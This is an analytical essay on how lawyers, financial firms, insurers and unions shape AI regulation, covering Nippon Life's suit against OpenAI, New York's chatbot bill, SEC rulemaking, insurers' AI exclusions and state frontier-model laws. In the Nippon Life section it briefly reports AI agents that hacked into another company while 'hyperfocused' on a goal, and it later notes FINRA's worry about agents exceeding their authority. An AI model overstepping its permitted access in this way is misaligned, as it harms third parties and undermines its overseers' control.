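Nippon Life's complaint (2026) accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, practising law without a licence and abusing the legal process. Allensworth told Marketplace in 2025 that when a chatbot writes a contract, it is hard to know whether to sue the person who typed the request or the company. In the Nippon Life case, Dela Torre was representing herself, which is legal, and that leaves only the company to sue.

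Illinois has two laws on unauthorised practice. One, from the 1800s, bars unlicensed people from practising law, and the other, from 1917, bars corporations from doing so. Kalish thinks the 1917 law is the obvious one to use against a company, but Nippon sued under the older one. The judge could therefore reject the claim without deciding whether a corporation may give legal advice through a chatbot.

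In May OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that people who misuse ChatGPT to file faulty motions are responsible for them (Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026)). It also argued that ChatGPT "advances access to justice" by helping people who have no lawyer, but that it can't have the knowledge or intent that some of Nippon's claims require. These two arguments are compatible, because a book of legal forms also helps people without intending anything, although Kalish accuses OpenAI of contradicting itself.

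Nippon's better reply is that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT. Nippon argues that a manufacturer is responsible for its tool, and that OpenAI trained this one and knew about Dela Torre's conversations because it monitors chats. Nippon has also pointed to OpenAI's report on AI agents that hacked into another company. In it, OpenAI called the agents "hyperfocused" on their goal, which Nippon says is hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI's models merely predict the next word.

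The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, and no bar association is a party to it. Nippon is suing to recover the cost of fighting Dela Torre's filings, and the ban on unlicensed practice is one of its three legal grounds.

### New York's chatbot bill

New York legislators have tried to extend the licensing laws to chatbots. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced bill S7263 in April 2025. Early versions would have barred chatbots from giving any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be a crime if an unlicensed person gave it, and would have let users sue (StateScoop). The company running the chatbot would have been liable, but not a developer that only licensed the technology to it, according to Yolin (2026), in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*. For example, a bank would have been liable for a chatbot on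 its website that used OpenAI's model, and OpenAI would have been liable for ChatGPT.

Gonzalez (2026), in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, justified the bill with the example of a chatbot that falsely tells users it is a doctor or lawyer and then harms them, but the bill's wording covered much more than that case. Bloomberg Law's opinion article *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) agreed that a chatbot with an invented bar number is a real problem, but objected that courts would have to guess where lawful information ends and professional practice begins.

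In January 2026 a committee of the New York State Bar Association supported the bill but wanted it narrower (*Memorandum in Support*, 2026). The committee worried that a law covering everything from optometry to interior design would be hard to enforce and might discourage legitimate uses of AI. It suggested starting with the professions where health, safety or constitutional rights are most at stake. If lawyers had only wanted to suppress a competitor, they would have had little reason to raise these objections.

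On 26 May the Senate sponsors replaced the wording. The new text, also used in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), forbids companies from knowingly letting their chatbots impersonate licensed professionals. The attorney general would enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, and the clause that let users sue is gone. Telling users that they are talking to a machine would not excuse a company, but it would not be liable if a user deliberately bypassed its safeguards. ChatGPT could probably still tell a tenant how to answer an eviction notice, as long as it did not pose as a lawyer.

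The amendment replaced a ban on advice with a rule close to Oregon's, which bars AI from calling itself a nurse. The bar committee was only partly responsible for the change. The amendment removed interior design from the list of professions but kept engineering and optometry. It also kept the requirement that the chatbot's notice be as large as the largest text on the website, which the committee had called impracticable.

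The Senate sent the bill to its Rules Committee on 5 June 2026 and had not voted on it by September (LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025)). The bill had reached the same committee in June 2025. If it doesn't pass before the two-year session ends at the end of December 2026, Gonzalez will have to reintroduce it. New York's drivers kept robotaxis out because the legislature did not act, but doctors and lawyers who want limits on chatbots need it to pass a law.

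### The free-speech defence

Legal advice consists of words, so people accused of unauthorised practice can invoke the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A court first decides whether the licensing law restricts speech or only conduct. If it restricts speech because of the topic or message, the court applies strict scrutiny, and the state usually loses. If it restricts speech for some other reason, the court applies intermediate scrutiny, and the state has to show that the law serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

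The nonprofit Upsolve tried this defence in New York. It wanted to train volunteers to give free advice to people sued over debts, mainly on how to complete a one-page form that the state had designed. One volunteer, John Udo-Okon, a pastor in the South Bronx, collected 114 signatures from people interested in his help. Everybody in the case agreed that the volunteers would be breaking the law.

A federal judge ruled for Upsolve in 2022 after applying strict scrutiny. In September 2025 the Second Circuit held that New York's rules restrict speech regardless of its topic or message, and sent the case back for intermediate scrutiny. In March 2026 a second judge, Lewis Kaplan, upheld the rules. In his opinion, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) reproduces at length, he called the quality of the volunteers' advice "beside the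 point" because the question was whether licensing protects people from bad advice in general.

Kaplan added that Upsolve could post its whole training guide online, including its advice on when to use each defence, but the volunteers could not apply the guide to one person's case. A chatbot resembles both the guide and the volunteers. Like a book, it is available to everybody, and courts protected a popular 1960s guide to avoiding probate because it gave general information. But a chatbot also answers questions about the user's own lawsuit, which on Kaplan's reasoning requires a licence. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as the company's speech.

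On 30 March 2026 the Supreme Court refused to review the Second Circuit's ruling (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit*, 2026). Upsolve has since appealed Kaplan's decision. According to Shapiro's *Amicus Brief*, which supports Upsolve, the main question now is whether the state must produce evidence that Upsolve's advice harms anyone. If the court rules that it must, states defending these rules against an AI company might also have to show that the company's advice is worse than what people would otherwise get.

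Other free-speech challenges to licensing laws have had mixed results. Michael Jones, a drone photographer in North Carolina, wanted to sell aerial maps that showed distances and areas, but the state's board for surveyors told him he needed a surveyor's licence. In 2024 the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld the rule. It saw the licence requirement as mainly a regulation of professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally, so it applied a lenient test.

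The Fifth Circuit, by contrast, struck down parts of Texas's licensing law for psychologists in 2016 because the law could have stopped ordinary people from giving certain kinds of advice, even for free (Haynes Boone's *Haynes and Boone Wins Fifth Circuit Ruling* (2016)). Judges seem more willing to accept a licensing requirement when the unlicensed person is selling something that looks like a professional service. That pattern would not help companies that charge for legal AI, though Upsolve lost even though its service was free.

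### Bad advice and no advice

The bar defends the ban by arguing that clients cannot tell good legal advice from bad until it is too late. Lawyers can now point to citations invented by AI as an example. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief with cases that ChatGPT had made up. A database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin now lists more than a thousand court cases worldwide that involve material invented by AI.

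Licensed lawyers filed a large share of those documents, so a licence doesn't prevent the mistake. But it does make the lawyer accountable, because a court can impose a fine, the bar can suspend the licence and the client can sue for malpractice. People who rely on a chatbot usually bear the loss themselves, and Dela Torre, if Nippon's account is right, gave up sound advice for wrong advice.

AI use is growing quickly among people without lawyers. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of court filings by people representing themselves, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. Detection tools make mistakes, so the figure is only an estimate of AI use. It also includes good filings as well as bad, so it doesn't measure how many people AI harms.

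The reply to the bar is that most of these people would never have hired a lawyer. According to the Second Circuit's opinion, debt collection makes up about a quarter of all lawsuits in New York's state courts, and in 70% to 90% of those cases the defendant never responds and automatically loses. Some of those defendants do not owe the money. Markovich overstates the need for help in writing that 92% of Americans with a legal problem don't get the help they need. The figure appears to come from a survey for the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, that covered only people on low incomes.

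Suppose that 1,000 people are sued over debts and 800 of them would not respond. If a chatbot persuaded 200 of the 800 to file an answer and got a tenth of the answers wrong, 180 people would have a usable defence they would otherwise have lost. Most of the other 20 would be no worse off, since they were going to lose anyway, though one might admit to a debt too old for the creditor to enforce. As with robotaxis, the harm depends on what the machine replaces, and most debtors, unlike Dela Torre, would have no lawyer for it to replace.

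This argument leaves out the opposing party. Nippon had to respond to filings that, according to the Stanford article, courts found served no legitimate purpose, and judges had to read them. Making a lawsuit almost free to write helps a tenant with a real defence, but it hurts anyone whose opponent won't stop filing. Licensing protects opponents a little, because a lawyer who files nonsense risks punishment. Courts could protect them more directly by restricting people who repeatedly file baseless motions, whether or not they use AI.

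### Utah and Arizona

Utah and Arizona have deliberately loosened their rules. In 2020 Utah's supreme court created a trial scheme, known as a sandbox, that let firms owned by non-lawyers, and services that use software or trained non-lawyers, offer legal help supervised by a special office. From January 2021 Arizona's supreme court let non-lawyers own law firms and share their fees, which nearly every other state forbids. Arizona had licensed more than 100 such firms by 2025.

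In the scheme's early years, Utah's office recorded roughly one complaint of harm for every several thousand services. That is encouraging but not conclusive, because people may not know they got bad advice. If there were one complaint for every 5,000 services and only one harmed customer in 100 complained, the true rate of harm would be one in 50. Utah also published no comparable rate for ordinary lawyers. Arizona's experience is weaker evidence about AI, because the lawyers in its new firms still give the advice and are accountable to the bar for it.

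In both Utah and Arizona, a court made up of former lawyers opened the legal market without waiting for legislators. Opponents of driverless vehicles also tended to lose when an official body could give permission by itself, as in California. But those officials did not come from the profession whose market they were opening, so Utah and Arizona are a stronger sign that lawyers' control over their own rules does not always protect them from competition.

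### Whom the ban stops

Lawyers have not kept AI out of legal advice, even though existing rules favour them and the side that existing law favoured usually won the fights over driving. ChatGPT answers questions about individual lawsuits in every state, while the ban on unlicensed legal practice has stopped a pastor from giving advice based on a training guide that independent experts had reviewed.

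Unlike New York's permit rule for robotaxis, the ban on unauthorised practice of law has no effect until somebody finds an offender and goes to court. That is easiest against a small company that advertises legal help, like DoNotPay, or against volunteers who ask for permission first. OpenAI had millions of users before most bar associations had considered the question, and a bar that sued it would face a much richer opponent and possibly an antitrust claim. OpenAI's position resembles Uber's in 2014 more than Waymo's in 2026. A legal default seems to work only if it is enforced before the product has customers, though this explanation was devised after the outcome was known, as were the exceptions for California's trucks and South Korea's vans.

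Lawyers may also want the ban less than drivers wanted theirs, because they can use AI in their own work. Allensworth told Marketplace that being unable to use these tools will soon be malpractice for a lawyer, and expected that much of what now counts as practising law will stop needing a licence. Lawyers who write simple wills and contracts for individuals probably have the most to lose, and LegalZoom has been competing with them for 25 years.

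If this reading is right, by the end of 2027 no state will have stopped a general chatbot from answering people's questions about their own legal matters, though several may have banned presenting one as a lawyer. The clearest evidence against this reading would be a final judgment that OpenAI practised law without a licence in Illinois.

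## Do banks, brokers and insurers resist AI, or rules about AI?

Banks, brokers and insurers have used software to price loans and policies for decades, and their trade associations have shown little interest in slowing it. They have opposed rules written specifically for AI, and so far they have mostly succeeded. The licensed incumbents in finance are often large firms that build or buy the technology and keep the savings when it replaces staff.

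### Licences for firms as well as people

An American stockbroker has to pass exams, register, and work through a registered brokerage firm, which is responsible for what its brokers do. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulating body funded by brokerage firms, requires each firm to supervise its business under Rule 3110. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) applies that rule to AI. A firm should evaluate an AI tool before using it and is responsible for the tool whether it built or bought it. A chatbot's messages to customers have to meet the same standards as an employee's. The notice created no new duties, so firms had little reason to object.

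Rule 3110 also comes close to requiring human sign-off, since a licensed supervisor has to review the firm's transactions. But the supervisor can use software to pick out the trades that need a closer look, so one person can cover thousands of trades. This makes the cost per trade tiny, unlike the cost of an operator in every robotaxi.

AI agents that act on their own put more strain on this arrangement. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* describes agents that devise and carry out trading strategies with varying amounts of human oversight. According to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*, FINRA is concerned about agents that act without human sign-off, exceed their authority or are hard to audit. Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee have also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main federal securities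 regulator, how it views trading by agents on retail platforms (Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*). Regulators and legislators are pressing for a person to stay involved more than brokers are.

### Robo-advisers

Robo-advisers, software services that choose and manage a customer's investments, reached the public around 2010 with start-ups such as Betterment and Wealthfront. Both registered with the SEC as investment advisers under a 1940 law. Federal law licenses the advisory firm and doesn't require it to pass an exam, so a company with hardly any human advisers could qualify. In 2017 the SEC's staff issued guidance on how robo-advisers could meet an adviser's ordinary duties, for instance by asking customers enough questions. Massachusetts regulators were more doubtful, and suggested in 2016 that a fully automated service might not be able to do everything the law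 expects of an adviser.

The incumbents copied the start-ups instead of trying to outlaw them. Charles Schwab and Vanguard launched their own services in 2015 and soon managed more money than either start-up. Medallion owners could not have responded to Uber this way, because drivers with their own cars did not need a medallion.

Schwab's service also shows a kind of harm that regulators worry about. It charged no advisory fee but kept part of each customer's portfolio in cash, which Schwab's bank lent out at a profit. In 2022 Schwab paid $187 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled customers about why they held so much cash. Suppose a customer with $100,000 held $10,000 more in cash than was sensible. If cash paid 1% and other investments returned 6%, the customer would lose $500 a year, twice what a rival openly charging 0.25% would collect.

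Both sides of the later argument could cite this case. The SEC punished Schwab under existing law, so perhaps no new rule was needed. But the settlement came seven years after the launch, and existing law would generally have allowed the arrangement if Schwab had explained it honestly.

### The predictive-analytics proposal

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule under which disclosing a conflict of interest would not have been enough. The commissioners split three to two, according to *SEC proposes rules on predictive analytics, internet advisers* (Powell, 2023). Brokers and advisers would have had to determine whether the technology they used with investors put the firm's interests ahead of the investors', eliminate any such conflict or neutralise its effect, and keep records of doing so (SEC, 2023). For example, if a trading app learned that alerts about volatile shares made its users trade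 more, which earned the company money, the company would have had to retrain the model or stop using it for alerts.

MacGregor, Ponchione and colleagues (2023), in *Using Technology to Benefit Markets and Investors*, counted nearly 100 submissions to the SEC, mostly from industry and strongly opposed. They worked for the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), which represents brokers, investment banks and asset managers, and for its law firm. But the SEC's list of comments does include most of the well-known firms, among them Schwab, Fidelity, Morgan Stanley, J.P. Morgan and Robinhood, as well as Betterment and Wealthfront.

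The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) and 15 other trade groups asked the SEC to withdraw the proposal, calling it "outright hostile" to technology. Their best argument was that it was too broad. Its definition of covered technology included almost any calculation that guides an investor's behaviour, even retirement calculators and spreadsheets. The groups said that an online broker makes hundreds of thousands of code changes a year and would have to check each one. If a broker made 200,000 changes and spent ten minutes checking each, it would need about 17 full-time employees. Schwab could afford that, but a small firm that licenses its software from a vendor might not be able to see the code. The SEC conceded that some firms would find it difficult or impossible to evaluate a technology.

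The groups' other arguments were weaker. They warned that firms would have to bring back typewriters and fax machines, but the duty to remove a conflict applied only where the firm's interests actually came first. They also argued that existing duties already covered the same conduct, except toward fund investors and customers who choose their own trades. The second exception is large, because it includes most people who use trading apps. Mark Uyeda, one of the two commissioners who voted no, suggested limiting the proposal to any such gap in existing duties.

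In *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), SIFMA offered to discuss more suitable ways to address the SEC's concerns. Morningstar, an investment research company, thought the SEC's proposal tried to address too many problems at once, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC AI proposal would hurt retirement savers, industry group warns*. On the other side, the Consumer Federation of America (2023) argued that conflicts created by technology are too complex and change too fast for most investors to protect themselves. Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, replied to the industry that firms can now study a customer's trading patterns and target that customer with particular investments.

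The trade groups also argued that Congress had never given the SEC the power to write such a rule. That argument became much stronger in June 2024, when the Fifth Circuit struck down an SEC rule on private funds that relied partly on the same statutory provisions. The SEC was by then planning to publish a revised proposal, but it had not done so when its chair, Gary Gensler, left in January 2025. Under his successor, the commission withdrew the original proposal and 13 others in June 2025. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) states that any future attempt would need a new proposal.

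The Insured Retirement Institute, a trade group, said it had "strongly advocated" withdrawing or heavily revising these proposals (401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*). But the SEC dropped 14 proposed rules at once, so the change of president probably explains the withdrawal better than any one campaign. The industry's main achievement was delaying the rule until an election decided it. The Teamsters hope their lawsuit in California will also cause a delay.

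The SEC proposed another rule on the same day and adopted it eight months later, in March 2024, which suggests that the opposition mattered. That rule tightened an exemption that lets small online advisers register with the SEC instead of with states. It was much simpler, and the big brokers had little reason to care about it.

### Advisers, compliance officers and accountants

Individual advisers might have welcomed a rule that made automated rivals more expensive. The CFP Board (2023), which certifies more than 97,000 financial planners, was friendlier to the proposal than the firms were. It found the parts that might apply to planners consistent with its own standards, which already require planners to understand the assumptions behind their software. It also worried that a firm could use automated prompts to steer clients in ways the rules would forbid a planner to use in person. The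 board wrote that this would harm clients and "undermine the perceived value" of personal financial planning. Protecting clients and protecting planners' business were both reasons to support the same rule, as in Yandle's story, but the board still asked the SEC to look for less burdensome alternatives.

The National Association of Insurance and Financial Advisors, by contrast, signed the letter asking for the rule to be withdrawn. The National Society of Compliance Professionals also signed, even though its members check that firms follow rules and would have had more work under this one. People in finance do not always lobby for rules that would keep them employed, perhaps because their associations have close ties to the firms that employ them.

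Neither the CFP Board nor the trade groups asked the SEC to require a person to approve AI advice. Advisers usually earn a percentage of the money they manage, so software that lets them take on more clients can raise their income. Clerks and analysts have more to fear from AI, but few belong to a union. SIFMA says it speaks for the industry's nearly one million employees, but its members are the firms that decide how many of those employees to replace.

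Accountants already have a sign-off rule. A public company must have a registered accounting firm audit its accounts, and an identifiable partner is responsible for the audit. In 2024 the audit regulator updated its standards for software that analyses a company's records and kept the auditor responsible for the evidence. Tax work is more open, since most states let anyone prepare a return for pay.

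Many states have recently dropped the requirement that accountants complete a fifth year of university study, because too few people were qualifying. The accountants' national institute supported the change, though Stigler would have expected the profession to keep that barrier. As with Japan's taxi companies, a shortage of workers seems to make an industry less inclined to shut others out.

### What insurers told their own regulators

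State commissioners regulate American insurers and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI, which tells companies how regulators interpret existing law, rather than a model law for legislatures to pass. InsuranceNewsNet's *Advocates say NAIC effort on AI 'devoid of any guidance'* reports that the bulletin makes no rules and does not address proxy discrimination, in which a model uses data such as postcodes as a stand-in for race. The commissioner who was the bulletin's main author now works at a law firm.

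In 2025 the commissioners asked whether they should write a model law. According to the minutes in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2025), all seven industry associations that spoke called a model law premature or unnecessary. They included NAMIC and APCIA, the two groups that had asked Congress for access to driverless cars' data. NAMIC's representative compared AI to a calculator or a spreadsheet. Groups speaking for hospitals, cancer doctors, emergency physicians, patients and consumers wanted stricter rules.

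The medical groups wanted insurers to have a clinician review every denial, as California's law on coverage decisions requires. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association replied that its members already do this. A law that required only clinician review would change little for them, so insurers probably objected more to other things a model law might contain, such as tests for bias. Doctors and hospitals were asking for rules on insurers' AI rather than their own. Colorado's representative pointed out that doctors and hospitals there had begun to use AI themselves when they learned that an insurer was using it to review their requests. When Vermont's representative asked whether health care organisations had comparable standards, the emergency physicians' group offered to send examples.

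Actuaries, who calculate insurers' risks, took a middle position. Their academy wanted broad standards for insurers of every size and for the vendors that supply their models. It did not ask for a rule requiring an actuary to approve each model, though such a rule would have suited its members.

Regulators were divided as well. New Hampshire and Virginia preferred to wait, and Colorado wanted to continue. In September 2025 the group considered whether to pursue a law for health insurance alone or wait for the results of a trial of its AI evaluation tool, a set of questions that examiners ask insurers (NAIC (2025)). Trade groups heavily criticised the tool too, according to Hilton (2025) in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. The commissioners went ahead with the trial anyway, and 12 states were using the tool by August 2026. They needed no legislative vote because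 they already had the power to examine insurers.

As of August 2026, about half the states had adopted a bulletin, and there was still no model law (Ross, 2026, *Colorado commissioner urges action toward an AI model law*). Like New York's drivers, insurers won as long as nothing passed. The commissioners have conceded that they need to move faster (Hilton, *State insurance regulator on pace of AI rules*).

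### Refusing to insure other companies' AI

Insurers also judge AI when a customer asks them to cover its mistakes. Most business policies don't mention AI, so an ordinary policy might cover a loss caused by a chatbot. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for much of the industry, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a lawyer who has seen more and more insurers file to use the exclusions.

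The exclusions apply to general liability policies, which pay when a business injures somebody, damages property or commits certain wrongs such as defamation. The broadest exclusion removes cover for all three kinds of claim if they arise from generative AI. A second, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover only for wrongs such as defamation. If a landlord's chatbot gave a tenant dangerous advice about wiring and the building burned, the first exclusion would leave the landlord without cover but the second would not. If the chatbot falsely called a former tenant a thief, either exclusion would leave the landlord without cover. The third exclusion deals with claims over products and finished work.

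The wording defines generative AI as a trained system that can create content or responses, so it should not reach an older model that only produces a credit score. It also matters less to doctors, lawyers and brokers than it might seem, because general liability policies seldom cover bad professional advice, which they insure separately. Losing a client's money also causes no physical injury. Insurers could add similar exclusions to those separate policies. Fenwick, a law firm, finds that insurers exclude AI more often than they explicitly cover it.

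A few months before the exclusions appeared, property insurers' associations told commissioners that AI was just another tool. The exclusions treat it differently from ordinary tools such as calculators, which have no standard exclusion. The two positions can be consistent, because an insurer can test its own models but not its customers'. Still, the exclusions are a sign that insurers regard generative AI as a risk they cannot yet price.

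Refusing cover is a poor form of oversight because it treats careful and careless companies alike. Suppose a small firm's chatbot has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100,000 loss, and the firm could halve that chance by spending $300 a year on testing. An insurer that covered the risk could cut the premium by $500 if it confirmed that the firm tested, so the firm would test. If insurers excluded the risk, a rich firm would still test, because it would bear the whole loss. But a firm with only $40,000 could lose no more than that before going bankrupt, so testing would save it just $200 a year on average, and it wouldn't test. If the chatbot then caused the loss, the victim would go without the remaining $60,000.

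The exclusions can't keep AI off the market either, because no general law requires businesses to insure their chatbots as they must insure their cars. The exclusions may make some companies more cautious, and they give insurers time to collect claims data they could use to set prices. Insurance News quotes a forecast that the 2026 renewals would give the first real indication of how widely insurers would use the exclusions.

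### Opposing new rules, defending old ones

Owning the technology seems to make firms oppose rules about it, though mainly new ones. SIFMA told the White House's science office in March 2025 that existing law covered every risk identified so far from financial firms' use of AI, and that Congress should override state AI laws (SIFMA's *Request for Information on the Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025)).

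Firms can also use human sign-off to escape oversight, the reverse of how drivers use it. A 2026 Colorado law on automated decisions about matters such as credit covers systems that "materially influence" the outcome. In *Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology and Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), SIFMA asked the state to judge influence by how far people are involved, and to accept that software which sorts cases for human review does not materially influence the decision. If Colorado agreed, a firm could avoid many of the law's duties by having an employee look at the cases its software sets aside. That employee may add very little, as Cigna's doctors showed with their batches of denials.

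But the same industries have also argued for oversight. Colorado's insurers resisted a 2021 law that put their use of data and algorithms under the insurance commissioner. When legislators gave the attorney general broad authority over AI in 2026, they exempted insurers because of that law. Michael Conway, the commissioner, told Ross that the industry was "exceptionally happy" to stay with a regulator it knew. Conway wants a model law, so he has reason to say this, but insurers said much the same when they defended state control over car insurance.

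Financial firms also defend strict rules when a rival would escape them. SIFMA has opposed broad exemptions from securities law for companies that trade shares as digital tokens (SIFMA's *Tokenized Securities Markets Require Strong Investor Protections, Not Broad Exemptive Relief*). When the SEC's staff let some software for preparing crypto trades operate without broker registration, SIFMA complained that the regulator might learn about harm only after it happened (SIFMA's *Staff Statement Regarding Broker-Dealer Registration of CUIs*). But when consumer groups made a similar case for acting early on predictive analytics, SIFMA had called the harm speculative.

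The crypto letters may be right about the danger, and a rule that suits brokers can still protect investors. But the letters suggest that a firm's attitude to oversight depends on whom it would bind. General chatbots could soon provide another test. If they began to take customers from brokers and advisers, the associations that fought the SEC's proposal could already invoke the 1940 law against them, since it covers most companies paid to give personal advice about securities.

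## Do these coalitions affect oversight of the most capable AI models?

Associations of doctors, lawyers and insurers have had little to do with the laws that govern the most capable AI models. Unions have supported those laws, but AI companies, investors and groups worried about catastrophes have done most of the lobbying. Incumbents probably mattered more in 2025, when Congress tried to override state AI laws of every kind. Anyone who defended a state's rules on insurance or driverless trucks was also defending its rules on AI developers.

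The state laws on therapy, insurance denials and driverless trucks are use rules, which govern AI in one kind of work. A model rule governs the developer of a general AI system, whatever its customers do with it. Use rules can't prevent some dangers. For example, requiring a licensed engineer to approve code wouldn't stop someone from asking a chatbot for help with a cyberattack.

### The main model rules

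California's first attempt to regulate the most capable models, SB 1047, would have required outside audits and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, the month he signed the doctors' bill on insurance denials. SB 53, which he signed a year later, relies on disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe, defined as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. They must follow the framework, but the state does not decide how strict it should be.

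New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy much of SB 53. According to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026), Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit every year, while New York requires one when a developer becomes large enough for the law to apply.

| Law | Time to report a serious incident | Outside audit | Largest fine | Takes effect |
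|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | None | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Once | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | Every year | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2028 |

The Illinois auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, pointed out that a company could pass the audit and still release something dangerous.

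The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

### Who lobbied on the model rules

The California Senate Rules Committee (2025) lists 48 supporters of SB 53, many of them groups that campaign on AI safety, children or technology. Three are labour organisations, namely the state labour federation, the Iron Workers and the service workers' union SEIU, which also opposes robotaxis. All eight opponents are business associations. No association of doctors, lawyers or insurers appears on either side.

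Doctors could have joined in. The California Medical Association sponsored AI bills in 2024 and 2025. *Professional Prerogatives*, a newsletter from the venture capital firm Lux Capital, quotes the American Medical Association's claim to have won more than 100 state fights since 2019 against letting nurses and others do more of doctors' work. But SB 53 neither takes work from doctors nor gives them any. Labour had slightly more at stake, since the bill gave unions three of the 14 seats on a body that would plan a public computing cluster. Even so, a list of supporters does not show how hard each one worked, and the labour federation was also pushing its ban on driverless deliveries that year.

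Industry opposition changed the text of California's AI safety bill. To answer opponents, legislators dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). For a company just above the revenue threshold, the largest fine for one violation fell from 10% of a year's revenue to 0.2%. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, became the first large AI company to back the bill, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

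New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 despite opposition from groups including NetChoice, a trade group, and the American Innovators Network, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). The network is backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000, according to state disclosure records cited in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. One contract covered "hyperlocal activation services", such as recruiting supporters and organising online petitions. Uber had used similar methods with riders who feared losing a service, but a chatbot's users would lose nothing if its developer had to write a safety plan. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reports that Alphabet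 and Meta also concentrated their lobbying spending on bills like RAISE.

The industry did better with Governor Hochul. She signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the final version followed in March. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the amendment cut the largest fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. According to sources quoted in Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, her proposed changes went further than the city's technology lobby, Tech:NYC, had sought. The act's supporters had no group of voters behind them comparable to the drivers who opposed her robotaxi plan two months later.

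By 2026 the largest developers were willing to accept a state rule on AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, and only five senators voted against it. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law also bars Illinois cities from regulating AI. States took control of ride-hailing away from their cities in much the same way.

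Some critics would see all this as capture. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, uses Stigler and Olson to argue that laws written for a particular technology end up serving the biggest companies, and that general law, such as the right to sue for harm, usually works better. The history of SB 53's amendments partly supports this. But the higher revenue threshold also spared smaller rivals, which a company trying to keep them out would not want. Leaving existing law unchanged would also keep the professions' licensing laws, which protect incumbents far more than SB 53 does.

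### Congress and the state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that restrict AI, as part of President Trump's budget bill. The ban covered both AI models and automated decisions, so it threatened any state rule on AI models as well as California's limits on insurers' software. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, says vague wording from Senator Ted Cruz's team made the ban broader than the team publicly claimed. In July the Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

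Several groups of incumbents had something to lose from the proposed ban on state AI laws. The Teamsters opposed it, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, who led the effort to remove it, wanted to protect a Tennessee law against using AI to copy musicians' voices. But 40 state attorneys general and many child safety campaigners also opposed the ban, and the 99 to 1 vote to remove it does not show whose objections mattered. Incumbents were also divided, since SIFMA, the securities industry's association, had asked Congress to override state AI laws.

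Rules for the most capable models benefited from the defeat of the ban on state AI laws, whoever deserves the credit for it. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act a few weeks before the vote, and California's passed SB 53 two months after it. The states would have struggled to enforce either if the ban had become law. The Teamsters and the musicians could help protect these laws on catastrophic risks without being worried about those risks themselves. A second attempt at a ban, attached to the annual defence bill, also failed.

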